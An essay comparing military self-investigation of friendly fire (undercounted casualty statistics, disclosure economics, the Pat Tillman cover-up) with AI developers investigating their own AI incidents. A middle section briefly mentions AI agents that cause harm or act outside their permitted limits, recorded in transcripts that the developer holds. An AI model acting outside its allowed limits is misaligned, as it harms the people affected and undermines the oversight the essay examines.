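# How militaries investigate their own friendly fire, and what this suggests about AI developers investigating their own failures

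## Who investigates an error, who publishes the result, and why errors go missing

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is death, injury or damage that armed forces cause to their own side or their allies while trying to fight an enemy. In a July 1755 letter, George Washington described British troops who panicked during Braddock's defeat and fired volleys into their own ranks. The letter is one of the older entries in the U.S. Army Military History Institute's bibliography *"Friendly" Fire* (2010).

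After a friendly-fire incident, the armed forces whose troops fired usually investigate and decide what the public hears. Official counts of friendly-fire casualties have often been far lower than later recounts. AI companies are now in much the same position. When one of their systems does damage or gets outside its limits, the company tends to hold the records, run the inquiry and write the account that everyone else reads. It is an open question whether the military record is a fair guide to how these companies will behave.

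A self-investigation is an institution's inquiry into its own conduct. Under-reporting means that fewer errors are reported than occur. People may have failed to notice an error, put it in the wrong category or hidden it, so the term does not imply wrongdoing. Custody of evidence refers to who holds the recordings, logs or physical remains, and who can alter, destroy or withhold them.

The official American definition of friendly fire is in the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011). Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, still listed this instruction in May 2026. The definition covers contractors and aid volunteers who accompany the force, as well as wrecked equipment, even when nobody is hurt. The people shooting must be fighting an enemy or think they are, so an accident on a training range doesn't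 count. The mistaken killing of local civilians doesn't count either. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm under slightly different circumstances.

### Who orders which inquiry

A single American friendly-fire death can set off several inquiries at once, with different purposes and very different rules about publication.

The main kind of investigation is the command investigation, which a commander orders and officers of the same service carry out. "Command investigation" is the Navy's term; the Pentagon calls it a "legal investigation" and the Army an "administrative investigation". The combatant commander, the senior officer over all US forces in a region, must convene one for every friendly-fire incident. The investigators establish the facts and collect evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public disclosure.

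Whoever orders such an inquiry has a good deal of power over it. Under the U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016), the appointing officer writes the memorandum that sets the purpose and scope, and can amend it during the inquiry. The same officer generally acts on the finished report too, and may approve, reject, modify or add to its findings. But any change has to fit the evidence in the file, and a lawyer reviews the report before the commander acts on it. The investigator should outrank the people under examination. An officer who is likely to be a witness may not order the inquiry, and one whose own policies or decisions it would examine is supposed to pass the matter up to the next superior. Sending friendly fire cases to the combatant commander also takes them away from the unit that fired, but still leaves them with the person responsible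 for the campaign.

The only purpose of a safety investigation is to stop the same thing happening again. The service that suffered most of the loss normally runs it, and nobody who works on it may work on the command investigation of the same event. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. The Department of Defense bars anyone from using the confidential statements, or the investigators' own findings, to discipline people or settle claims, and it refuses to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. The chairman and ranking member of each armed services committee in Congress can ask to read parts of a report at a briefing, but cannot pass them on. A service's safety center may publish a version without the date, place or names. Otherwise, the findings can generally be released only when the event is more than 30 years old. Confidentiality makes sense because pilots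 and gunners talk more freely when their words cannot end their careers, but it also means the public will probably never read the frankest account of a friendly-fire incident.

Criminal investigators also look into friendly-fire deaths, which the U.S. Army's *Army Fatal Incident Family Brief Program* (2015) requires them to treat as potential homicides until they can rule out a crime. They share what they can with the command investigator and the family, but may withhold information that would compromise the case.

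An inspector general is an official inside a government department who audits it with some independence from its chain of command. Congress created the federal offices in 1978, according to The Star's *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). The Pentagon's office, the DoW Office of Inspector General, has more than 1,750 staff. It can pick its own subjects and also takes requests. In April 2026, for example, it announced an evaluation of the department's use of US airspace that leaders of a House committee had asked for (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). Its reports are often public, with redactions.

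That independence has weakened recently. President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general across the government in 2025, The Star reported. On 30 September that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a seven-day "credibility assessment" of every complaint to the military's inspectors general. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul Sparks Oversight Alarm*, officials must dismiss complaints that fail, including those that arrive more than a year after the event or bring no new evidence. Hegseth said he wanted faster investigations and fewer repeat complaints. The one-year limit matters for friendly fire because a soldier who decides after eighteen months to dispute the official account of a death would be too late.

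In all of these inquiries the evidence stays with the department. The Naval Justice School's *JAGMAN Investigations Handbook* (2024) sensibly advises locking up the logs, firearms and bullets and recording everyone who handles them, but the command keeps custody. When an accident involves both a military and a civil aircraft, the National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian agency that investigates crashes, has priority and first claim on the evidence. Under the Department of Defense instruction, military members may take part only by invitation and have no say in the board's decision on probable cause. This is a fully outside investigation, because the people who run it do not answer to the department, they set the scope, and the department cannot edit the conclusion. The instruction has no equivalent for friendly fire between military units.

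### Five places where an error can drop out

For a friendly-fire incident to reach the public record as friendly fire, several things have to go right in sequence.

Someone has to notice a friendly fire incident before anyone can investigate it as one. In a night firefight, a unit may honestly believe that the enemy fired the fatal round. The U.S. Army regulation accounts for the fact that the military medical examiner is sometimes the first to suspect friendly fire. The examiner can ask criminal investigators for ballistic tests on whether a fragment is of American or allied origin. Soldiers who survive get no autopsy, so friendly fire wounds are presumably easier to miss than deaths.

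Someone then has to classify the event correctly. The Army's casualty report has a field for the "inflicting force", where a unit that suspects friendly fire enters "Buddy" for US forces, "Amigo" for allies, or "Unknown". This early label affects who handles the inquiry. A general may hand the inquiry into a hostile-fire death to a more junior commander, while friendly-fire cases go up to the combatant commander. If an investigator on a hostile-fire case finds signs of friendly fire, the U.S. Army requires that officer to stop at once and report it, which is a good rule but depends on the officer looking for such signs.

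Broad categories in old casualty records can hide friendly fire. For the expedition into Mexico of 1916–17, the Army's Surgeon General reported 32 "in-action wounds", 26 of them fatal, and separately 107 "gunshot wounds", 40 of them fatal. The compiler at the U.S. Army Military History Institute wondered whether this meant American troops had shot more than three times as many Americans as the enemy had. Many of the 107 were probably accidents in camp, which today's definition of friendly fire would exclude, but the printed totals don't show how many.

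An error can also never be properly investigated. Naval commanders may begin with a preliminary inquiry, which should take no more than three working days and need not produce a written report. The Naval Justice School handbook lists taking no further action as a proper outcome when the incident is "likely to be of little interest outside the immediate command". A combatant commander must convene a command investigation into known friendly fire, but this duty doesn't cover a burst of fire that misses everyone and breaks nothing, because the definition of friendly fire excludes it.

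In the U.S. Army, the officer who appointed the inquiry into a death generally also controls release of the report. The family hears first, then interested offices in the department, then Congress, then the press and public. Under the Army's regulation, everyone after the family gets the report only on request. The release authority may not withhold something merely because it would be painful for the family to read, and must send them a letter explaining the redactions in general terms. Delay can have some of the same effect as secrecy. American guns fired on American troop carriers over Sicily in July 1943, and in April 1944 the Army's head of public relations was still explaining in the *Army Navy Register* why the news had taken so long.

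Last, if the first account was false, someone has to correct it. First reports from a battle are often wrong through no one's fault. The Army's casualty office compares the finished, unredacted report with what officers first told the family, and the unit files a supplementary casualty report if the facts have changed. This corrects what the family was told and the Army's own file, but news stories from the first week need a separate correction.

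Small losses at each of these points add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 friendly-fire incidents and that 80 percent get past each point. People notice 80 of them, classify 64 correctly, investigate 51 and release findings on 41, and the public ends up with a correct account of 33. This can happen without anyone lying, and each office could fairly claim that it gets things right four times out of five. If 90 percent got past each point, the public would end up with a correct account of 59. Making release perfect and changing nothing else would raise the 33 only to 41. The calculation also treats all incidents alike. In practice, embarrassing incidents may well be more likely to drop out at several points, and the 33 that remain would then make the military's record look better than it is.

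### When silence pays

Some errors go missing by accident, because people misperceive what happened or the paperwork is faulty. Institutions also choose to keep quiet about some errors, and economists have a fairly exact theory of when they will do so, which grew out of questions about companies and their investors.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a result about when institutions disclose information voluntarily. Suppose an institution has information that outsiders want, the outsiders know it has it, and it wants them to think well of it. It can withhold the information but, in the words of *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), it "can share nothing but the truth". If all such institutions stayed silent, outsiders would assume that each had average news, so those with the best news would gain by disclosing it. The average among the silent would then be lower, so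 those with the next best news would disclose theirs too. This would continue until only those with the very worst news were silent, and outsiders could then infer from the silence how bad the news was. Economists call this unraveling, and if it always happened, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has a forecast, so an institution with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this theme as common to several later models, in which unraveling fails when outsiders are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

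To see how large the effect is, suppose the news is a number between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely, and the institution learns it with probability p. An institution that learns the news discloses it if it is above some threshold t and withholds it if it is below. At the threshold, the institution must do equally well by disclosing or withholding, so t must equal the value outsiders expect when they hear nothing.

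Outsiders hear nothing in two situations. Either the institution knows nothing, which has probability 1 − p and an average value of ½, or it knows something bad, which has probability p × t and an average value of t/2. Weighting the two gives

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

and solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

This equation applies when disclosure has no cost. It is a special case of one that *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adapts from a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. The rest of the arithmetic follows from the special case.

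| Chance that the institution is informed (p) | It withholds news below (t) | Overall chance that it is hiding something | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

The threshold falls as p rises. The institution hides the worst 41 percent of what it learns when p is 0.5, and the worst 24 percent when p is 0.9. But an institution that gets better at finding its own errors also has more to hide, and the total amount hidden, shown in the third column, rises until p reaches 0.75. It falls a long way only when outsiders are close to certain that the institution knows.

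So it matters a great deal whether outsiders know that evidence exists, even if they never see what is in it. Dye's later paper *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* separates knowing that information exists from knowing its contents. Some investors in it find out whether the firm has received information, and the more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be before the firm withholds it. Similarly, a command can safely say "we have nothing to report" if it alone holds the cockpit recording and knows of it, but not if a third party has a copy or everybody knows there is one.

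The theory leaves out several things that matter for armies, including lying and penalties. The example allows for silence but not for a false first account. Bertomeu and colleagues' more general version does allow for penalties. It gives each institution a private cost of disclosure, which outsiders cannot see and which turns negative where staying silent brings punishment. This flexibility is useful because, in their sample of company earnings forecasts, a substantial share of the news that companies volunteered was bad, which classical models without varying costs would rule out.

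Unraveling can also fail when outsiders can respond in only a few ways, a case that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines. If a legislature can only fund a program or cancel it, the institution gains nothing by disclosing slightly better news, so the pressure to disclose disappears.

The sergeant who saw the tracer rounds, the colonel who appoints the investigator and the general who signs the report each have a career, and the same facts can affect those careers differently. Headquarters can be unaware of an error because someone lower down kept quiet. That person may also have had unselfish reasons. The U.S. Army's military police manual *FM 3-19.4* lists several effects of fratricide, including self-doubt among leaders, reluctance to use deadly force, loss of initiative and a general decline in cohesion and morale. An officer who believed that list could keep a friendly-fire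 finding quiet and think it would help the troops.

### What would count as a match

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a computer. A transcript is the stored record of what an agent did, including its written reasoning if the developer keeps it. For AI systems, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits.

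The comparison with a battlefield is awkward because an AI agent can leave a log of every command it ran, while an infantry company leaves memories and shell fragments. Logs should mean that fewer errors go missing at the first stage, when someone has to notice them. But the developer normally holds the logs, and there may be far more of them than anyone reads, so it can honestly be unaware of an error recorded on its own disks. In Dye's terms, outsiders may be sure that the evidence exists and still not know whether the developer has looked at it.

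If the military record predicts what developers do, incidents that outsiders could see should reach the public sooner and more fully than incidents visible only in the developer's logs. First accounts that turn out to be wrong should also mostly favour the developer, and the correction should tend to come from someone other than the developer. Outsiders who obtain the raw transcripts should find more incidents, or worse ones, than the developer reported.

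The evidence against would be the reverse of these, but a developer that volunteers a mild failure proves little, because an institution that hides only its worst news would do the same. Volunteering a serious failure that no outsider knew about or was likely to discover would be much stronger evidence. So would an outside review with full access to the transcripts that found nothing beyond what the company had already published, or a run of first accounts that erred about as often against the company as for it. Cases where another party held some of the evidence, such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, are especially useful because the developer's version can be checked against that evidence. A developer's silence alone is poor evidence either way, because a company with no incidents looks the same from outside as one that has not disclosed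 them.

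## Official counts of friendly-fire casualties and later recounts

For most of the twentieth century, the U.S. Army had only an estimate of its friendly-fire casualties, not a count. Officers and historians repeated that estimate, about 2 percent of all casualties, for years. When researchers went back to the medical records in the early 1990s, they found 10 percent or more. Much of the gap has a mundane explanation, though some of it may be due to the Army protecting itself.

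### Where the 2 percent came from

The estimate's authority comes mostly from *Amicicide* (1982), a study by Shrader, an Army lieutenant colonel who preferred that word to "fratricide". Shrader collected 269 incidents, mostly from the Second World War, in which nearly 4,000 people were killed or wounded. He could not calculate a rate from these incidents because nobody knows how many others went unrecorded, so he looked for a rate in four older statistics.

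The Army's Korean War figures list 0.6 percent of the killed and 1.9 percent of the wounded under "Accidents in the Use of Own Weapons". The figures for Southeast Asia list 1,326 of 46,397 hostile deaths, or 2.85 percent, under "misadventure". A survey of the first hundred men wounded in Korea found that their own side had hit two of them. A French general, Alexandre Percin, alleged that French artillery caused 75,000 of France's 4.9 million casualties in the First World War, about 1.5 percent.

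Shrader did not know whether the Korean category meant friendly fire, and he called the whole set "slim and slippery data". But he suggested a figure of less than 2 percent in both his introduction and his conclusion, and people remembered that figure.

*Friendly Fire: Will We Get It Right This Time?* (Sa'adah, 1992) traces the history of the French figure. A 1915 survey of hospitals behind the lines found that French guns had caused 2.2 percent of the artillery wounds. Percin applied this rate to all French artillery casualties and got roughly 75,000. He thought the result "certainly far below reality", but used it because all parties to a political argument could accept it. The US Infantry School's casebook *Infantry in Battle* then repeated the 75,000 without his warning. Shrader divided it by French casualties from every kind of weapon, which turned a deliberately low figure for artillery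 into a rate for friendly fire in general.

Shrader later retracted the 2 percent figure. He told a *Washington Post* reporter that it "wasn't by any means scientifically derived", although around the same time he was still defending it in print as a working figure. Specialists are unsure where the figure came from. In the Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (December 2025), the military historian Christopher Lawrence attributes it, with a question mark, to a different study of Second World War casualties.

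The Army had no better figures because its casualty paperwork did not identify friendly fire. Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* (1994) reports that, under the rules in force during the Vietnam War, a soldier shot by his own side was recorded as "Killed in Action" or "Result of Hostile Fire". Steinweg found no clear requirement to report friendly fire before 1985. A 1976 regulation provided a line for the force that had inflicted the wound, but Shrader noted that it gave no guidance on reporting friendly fire.

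### What the doctors had recorded

Sa'adah, an Army doctor in the Surgeon General's office, looked for casualty surveys, which are studies meant to examine every casualty in a defined fight and establish who caused each wound. Army doctors and weapons specialists had carried out several to learn about wounds and body armour, and had recorded friendly fire along the way. According to Sa'adah, no paper on friendly fire had mentioned any of these surveys before September 1992.

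James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, made the first of these counts on his own initiative. He kept a diary of the casualties who reached his aid station on New Georgia in 1943 and in Burma in 1944. He interviewed survivors during the month or two that his battalions rested after each campaign. He knew most of the men. By his own definition, which included accidents such as a soldier's gun catching on a twig, American weapons had caused 18 percent of 370 casualties. Sa'adah went through the printed case notes and removed the cases that didn't fit the Army's newer definition, which requires an intent to hit the enemy. By that definition, American weapons had caused 14 percent of the remaining 353 casualties.

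Three surgeons, a pathologist and three technicians carried out the Bougainville survey of 1944. They worked at the hospital that received nearly all the serious casualties from two divisions, and used interviews, X-rays and recovered fragments to identify the weapons that had caused the wounds. They also performed autopsies on about a quarter of the dead.

In Vietnam between 1967 and 1969, about 125 people collected evidence on 5,993 Army casualties from 1,867 engagements. They did not publish a friendly-fire count, so Sa'adah derived one by counting only wounds from four weapons that the enemy was unlikely to have: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, artillery and the Claymore mine.

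| Survey, under the narrower definition | Casualties | Share from friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 12% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 deaths | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% |
| Vietnam, autopsies only | 500 deaths | 10% |

The 24 percent is the least reliable of these figures. The pathologist chose bodies according to workload and their condition, and 91 is a small sample. The Vietnam rows could be wrong in either direction. The enemy captured some M16s, and wounds from those rifles would make the friendly-fire share look too high. But Sa'adah left out all of the roughly 1,400 wounds from mortars and hand grenades because the published table did not separate American weapons from enemy ones, and this could make the share look too low.

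Steinweg, an Army colonel at the Army War College, found a small set of cases for checking whether captured rifles accounted for deaths from M16 bullets. Pathologists had closely examined eleven men killed by these bullets. According to the records, friendly fire killed four of them and an enemy sniper killed one. The other six deaths were unexplained.

Steinweg put the friendly-fire rate for the century at 10 to 15 percent. Besides the surveys Sa'adah had used, he found the log of a doctor at an aid station in France in 1918, which attributed at least eight of 82 combat casualties to friendly fire. In Panama in 1989, friendly fire accounted for three of 23 combat deaths. His evidence from Korea is thin. In a study of one division, investigators could identify the weapon in only 47 percent of cases, and in one regiment they attributed three of 44 bullet wounds to friendly fire. The North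 Korean and Chinese armies used so many American guns that a bullet's calibre proved very little about who had fired it.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached a similar view in *Who Goes There* (1993), a report requested by the House Armed Services Committee. It called the 2 percent rule "almost certainly too low" and suggested that 15 to 20 percent "may be the norm". Most of the surveys support a lower figure. The 15 to 20 percent figure for Vietnam came from unpublished reports that a journalist had quoted.

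These three recounts are less independent than they look. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced Sa'adah's table, and Steinweg thanked Sa'adah for introducing him to the subject. Their agreement mostly shows that Sa'adah, the Office and Steinweg all found the same surveys convincing.

Separate Canadian evidence comes from Operation Veritable, the Allied attack into the Rhineland in 1945. During the operation, Brigadier E. C. Plow studied fragments that surgeons had removed from casualties. His estimates of the share of Allied casualties caused by friendly artillery ranged from 7 to 21 percent. Dermot Rooney, a historian who took part in the Dupuy Institute discussion, examined individual actions from the period and settled on about 15 percent. Plow's range is very wide, and Rooney could find the figures only in an appendix to another historian's book. Still, even the lowest figure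 is more than three times the old estimate, and it covers only artillery, in a European campaign quite unlike jungle fighting.

### Mock battles with automatic records

Training centres offered another way to check, because their equipment recorded who had shot whom. At the National Training Center in California, tanks fired coded lasers at each other and sensors on each vehicle registered the hits. A computer then matched each hit with a shot where possible.

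In the training-centre results that Steinweg cites for 1986 to 1990, 11 percent of direct-fire shots were aimed at the shooter's own side, and 25 percent in deliberate attacks. At a second centre, where infantry trained in wooded country, friendly fire caused about 7 percent of casualties. Steinweg saw no reason to expect lower rates in real war than in training, where nobody was in danger of dying and instructors drilled everyone in how to avoid these mistakes.

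An earlier study of the same desert centre, *Applying the National Training Center Experience* (Goldsmith, 1986), found far less friendly fire. Goldsmith went through the records of 83 battles and found 18 vehicles that their own side had "killed", which he put at a minimum of 1 percent of vehicle losses. He also found that 3.6 percent of artillery missions landed on friendly forces.

Some of the difference comes from the studies using different denominators, since many shots miss. The computer records were also incomplete, listing at least 40 percent of kills as having an unknown source, because most infantry weapons had no transmitter and signals sometimes failed to get through. The opposing force trained on the same ground all year and was very good at killing visitors, which made friendly fire a smaller share of the visitors' losses. The centres' records show that trained crews often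 fire at their own side, but they can't establish the rate in war.

### The jump in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. This figure excludes nine British soldiers killed by American aircraft. If the 2 percent figure for earlier wars was correct, the share had risen twelvefold.

Sources give several other percentages for the same war. If the wounded are included, friendly fire caused 107 of 615 casualties, or 17 percent. Salon's *Is the Army lying about friendly fire deaths?* (2009) cites an Army report that attributes 35 of 298 deaths to friendly fire, nearly 12 percent. That total is about twice the number of combat deaths, so it must include accidents and illness. The Center for Army Lessons Learned (1992), in *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, preferred to divide by everyone American fire had hit, including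 at least 20,000 Iraqis, and got "well under 1 percent".

That last method is a reasonable way to measure how often shooters make mistakes. But every enemy soldier killed makes the record look better, even one bombed by aircraft far from any American ground troops. The method also requires a count of enemy casualties, which armies rarely have. Sa'adah called such measures "machines for the perpetual generation of dishonest reports".

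Part of the jump certainly reflects better evidence rather than more friendly fire. American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which no one else on the battlefield had. The shells left traces of uranium on whatever they hit, so investigators could test a wrecked vehicle and know at once whether an American tank had hit it. Cameras mounted on weapons had recorded other incidents.

Physical traces had exposed friendly fire before. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits from shells loaded with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser, *San Francisco*. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that such evidence, where it exists, often reveals friendly fire that the participants did not know about.

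When the Pentagon announced the investigation's results in August 1991, more than five months after the fighting ended, the *Washington Post* reported in its headline that the friendly-fire tally had tripled. That implies an earlier figure of about twelve deaths, or 8 percent of the total. The uranium cannot account for all of the increase. In the Pentagon's list of incidents, fire from the Army's main tank, the M1A1, killed 14 people in other American vehicles. If nobody had identified those 14 deaths as friendly fire, the list would still include 21, or 14 percent of the total.

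Friendly fire accounts for roughly 10 to 15 percent of deaths in the older surveys, excluding the small autopsy series from Bougainville. If those surveys are about right, earlier undercounting explains around half of the apparent jump from 2 to 24 percent.

Because the Iraqis killed few Americans, a fairly small number of mistakes made up a large share of the deaths, so the other half doesn't have to mean that soldiers had become more careless. The list also includes seven Marines killed by a missile that malfunctioned and a soldier killed by a shell that burst early. The strictest definition of friendly fire would exclude these eight deaths, which would lower the share to 18 percent.

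Sa'adah thought the figure of 35 was, if anything, too low. Investigators had concentrated on suspicious cases and had not examined all 613 casualties on his list with an open mind. Combat commanders were also the main people reporting friendly fire, and they could be punished for it.

### One percent after 2001

In 2009 the Army told Salon that friendly fire had killed 24 of the 3,059 soldiers who died in Iraq (0.8 percent) and six of the 484 who died in Afghanistan (1.2 percent). It now put the rate for earlier wars at between 6 and 14 percent. The Army had therefore accepted the recounts of those wars, but the rates it reported for Iraq and Afghanistan were even lower than the discredited 2 percent.

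Other reports of the low figure add little evidence. StrategyPage (2010) counts 30 deaths in 55 incidents since September 2001, and 30 is also the sum of the Army's two numbers. CBS News reported 17 friendly-fire deaths out of 1,575 from an earlier stage of the wars, but the 1,575 covers all soldiers who had died, apparently including those killed in accidents.

The Army credited better training, leadership and equipment. Vehicles and aircraft now carried digital networks that showed crews where friendly units were. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Friendly fire still deadly in today's wars*, these networks had greatly reduced the danger. At the infantry training centre, friendly fire fell by about 40 percent soon after the Gulf War, which observers attributed to commanders taking more care over where artillery would land.

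Historians told Salon that they did not believe the numbers. Geoffrey Wawro called them "almost impossible", and Andrew Bacevich, a retired Army colonel, doubted that an army could suddenly stop making mistakes that have always been part of war.

The Army told the family of Lieutenant Kenneth Ballard that enemy fire had killed him in Najaf in May 2004, and admitted friendly fire only in September 2005. It also first blamed the enemy for Pat Tillman's death in Afghanistan in 2004. When an American tank killed two soldiers on a rooftop in Ramadi in February 2007, their families also first heard that the enemy had killed them. The Army's friendly-fire count includes all of these deaths, so corrections did happen, but the first classification was unreliable.

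The Army has not reclassified a more troubling case, the deaths of Albert Nelson and Roger Suarez-Gonzalez in Ramadi on 4 December 2006. Soldiers who were there said an American tank had fired on their building. Salon obtained helmet-camera footage in which a sergeant tries to report friendly fire by radio and a superior apparently overrules him. The Army maintained that two enemy mortar rounds had landed at once. It said its inquiry had produced 170 photographs and hundreds of pages of ballistic analysis, but it gave Salon only a heavily redacted ten-page summary, and outsiders cannot judge the case without the full file.

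Still, under-reporting would have to be very large to explain the whole drop. For the true rate in Iraq to be 10 percent, the Army would have had to miss or hide about 280 deaths. A different kind of fighting better explains most of the drop, and the figures for the invasion itself support this. Between 21 March and 30 April 2003, the enemy killed 90 Americans in action and friendly fire killed 19, or 17 percent of the total. The British lost eight to the enemy and six to friendly fire.

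In the fast-moving armoured war of 2003, the friendly-fire rate was not far below that of 1991, despite twelve years of better equipment. In the long insurgency that followed, roadside bombs killed many soldiers when no American was firing at anything. The comparison is imperfect because the 19 deaths cover all the services, while Salon's figures cover only the Army. It also doesn't rule out a smaller undercount, since dozens of missed deaths would be hard to see in these statistics. The veterans Salon interviewed described friendly fire that killed no one as surprisingly routine.

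### Not knowing and not saying

The surveys are good enough to refute the 2 percent estimate, but not to replace it with an exact figure. Shrader multiplied his rate by the 774,000 American casualties of the Second World War and got 15,480 victims of friendly fire. The Bougainville rate would give about 93,000, but that number would be no sounder than his, because it would apply a rate from two months on a jungle perimeter to the whole war, including the air campaign over Germany. The Vietnam survey was much larger, but it was in effect a collection of incidents, and its staff warned against treating it as a fair sample. Changing the definition alone lowered Hopkins's result from 18 to 14 percent.

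Most of the cases that make up the difference between 2 percent and 12 percent seem to have dropped out of the count early, without anyone lying, because nobody could tell who had fired or the form had no place to record it. If outsiders find many more incidents than an AI company has reported, the first thing to check is likewise whether anyone at the company was counting them.

The lack of curiosity is harder to excuse. Hopkins finished his report by 1945 and wrote that senior commanders probably did not know how many of their own men American soldiers were hitting. He could not recall anyone asking him about it. The Army did suppress some of his reports on his unit's medical condition, but Sa'adah found that friendly fire was not part of that dispute. The friendly-fire findings appeared in 1962 in an official medical history that anyone could read. In 1986, two military doctors stepped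 in to save the Vietnam records, which were about to be destroyed.

Funding was also short. Lawrence (2026) recalls in *Four Friendly Fire Reports* that two American analysts, Chuck Hawkins and Gene Visco, pushed for a full study but could not get the Defense Department to fund one. Syms (2008), a British defence analyst, asked whether large historical databases could survive an age of "project-centric funding and throw-away data".

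Some people also knew the details of friendly-fire deaths and preferred not to disclose them. During the Gulf War, the Marine Corps readily admitted that friendly fire had killed some of its men but was reluctant to say which ones. A spokesman doubted that breaking the deaths down would benefit the public or the families. Shrader listed several reasons why a commander might stay silent, including his own reputation, the morale of his troops, and the wish to avoid a quarrel with the unit that had fired.

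He also mentioned "the benefits and honors due the dead and wounded". The Purple Heart is the American medal for wounds and death in combat, and StrategyPage's *Morale* (2011) says that older rules reserved it for people whom the enemy had hit. If an officer accurately reported a death as friendly fire, the family could lose the medal. The article says this led troops and officers to avoid identifying such wounds correctly. It's a weak source, and it gives friendly-fire rates of 7 percent for Iraq and 11 percent for Afghanistan without support, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

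The recounts are evidence against a simple story in which the military closes ranks. Shrader, Sa'adah and Steinweg, who exposed the undercount, were all Army officers, and Army institutions produced or hosted their work, including Sa'adah's appendix entitled "The 2 Percent Nonsense". But they had no part in the incidents they studied, most of which were decades old. An officer investigating last week's death in his own division is in a very different position, and casualty statistics cannot show what he knew when he signed the report.

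## The death of Pat Tillman, 2004

Outsiders can follow almost hour by hour what officers knew and what they signed in the case of Corporal Pat Tillman. Tillman gave up professional American football to join the Army Rangers in 2002. Fellow Rangers shot and killed him in Afghanistan on 22 April 2004. The military investigated seven times and Congress once, and everyone who examined the shooting concluded it was friendly fire. Yet for five weeks after his death, the Army let Tillman's family and the public believe the enemy had killed him.

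### The shooting and the five weeks after it

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of Matters Related to the Death of Corporal Patrick Tillman* (2007) gives the most detailed account. A broken-down vehicle was delaying Tillman's platoon, so commanders split the platoon in two. Tillman's group drove through a canyon without trouble. The other group, which included his brother Kevin, had planned to take a different route but followed the first through the canyon and came under attack. Tillman's group heard the shooting, went back on foot and climbed a ridge to help.

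Neither group could reach the other by radio. When the second group's first vehicle left the canyon, its crew saw an allied Afghan soldier, who was next to Tillman, firing a rifle over their heads. They mistook him for an enemy and killed him and Tillman, then drove on and wounded the platoon leader and his radio operator in the village below.

| Date in 2004 | Who now knew that friendly fire was likely |
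|---|---|
| 22 April, at night | The company's first sergeant, from the private who had been beside Tillman |
| 23 April, by midday | The company and battalion commanders, and Colonel Craig Nixon, who commanded the regiment |
| By 25 April | Major General Stanley McChrystal, who ran the task force in Afghanistan, and the deputy commander of Army Special Operations Command |
| End of April | General Richard Myers, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
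| 6–13 May | General John Abizaid, the combatant commander |
| 18–20 May | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, according to Abizaid |
| 26–27 May | Kevin Tillman, then Tillman's widow, Marie |
| 29 May | Tillman's parents and the public |

The first casualty report, on the night of the shooting, attributed Tillman's death to "enemy forces". The inspector general accepted that the commanders believed this at the time. But Army rules required the unit to change the entry to "unknown" once it suspected friendly fire, and the casualty office would then have told the family that an investigation was under way. The man who handled the regiment's personnel records knew how to make the change but didn't, because Nixon had restricted the news to a small group that excluded him.

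Meanwhile, the regiment was hurrying to get Tillman a Silver Star, a medal for gallantry, in time for his memorial service. The major who drafted the papers learned on 25 April that the suspicion of friendly fire was correct. He recalled deleting the words "by enemy fire", but he didn't replace them. According to the final citation, Tillman stood "in the line of devastating enemy fire" and inspired his men "while mortally wounded". The only devastating fire he faced was American, and his head wounds would have killed him instantly.

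The papers also included two eyewitness statements stamped "original signed". Both soldiers told the inspector general they had not signed them. One soldier could not have seen what his statement described, and he thought a phrase in it was "hokey". The inspector general could not identify who had written the statements.

On 29 April McChrystal sent three senior commanders a confidential message saying that the investigation would probably find friendly fire. He wanted them to warn the President and the acting Army secretary, Les Brownlee, whose remarks might otherwise cause "public embarrassment if the circumstances of Corporal Tillman's death become public". He did not ask anyone to correct the award papers. Brownlee approved the medal that day without knowing about the investigation.

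Army Special Operations Command announced the award on 30 April in a press release that implied the enemy had killed Tillman. A Navy SEAL who was a friend of Tillman's repeated the story in his eulogy on 3 May, after a member of the regiment had read him parts of the citation. Lieutenant General Philip Kensinger, who headed Army Special Operations Command, represented the Army at the service. He later admitted that he had chosen not to tell the family that friendly fire was suspected.

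The battalion returned to its American base in late May, and Kevin Tillman met his platoon again. His commander got permission to tell him about the friendly fire before someone else did. The press was also about to report it. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Misleading Information From the Battlefield* (2008), these pressures help explain why the Army announced the finding on 29 May, the Saturday of a holiday weekend.

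Kensinger read a statement that Tillman had "probably" died from friendly fire, and took no questions. Abizaid's headquarters had asked for that word, although the investigator's finding was more definite. A Pentagon press officer then congratulated a colleague on perhaps limiting the damage. The Army corrected its false account only when other people were about to do so.

### Three investigations inside the Army

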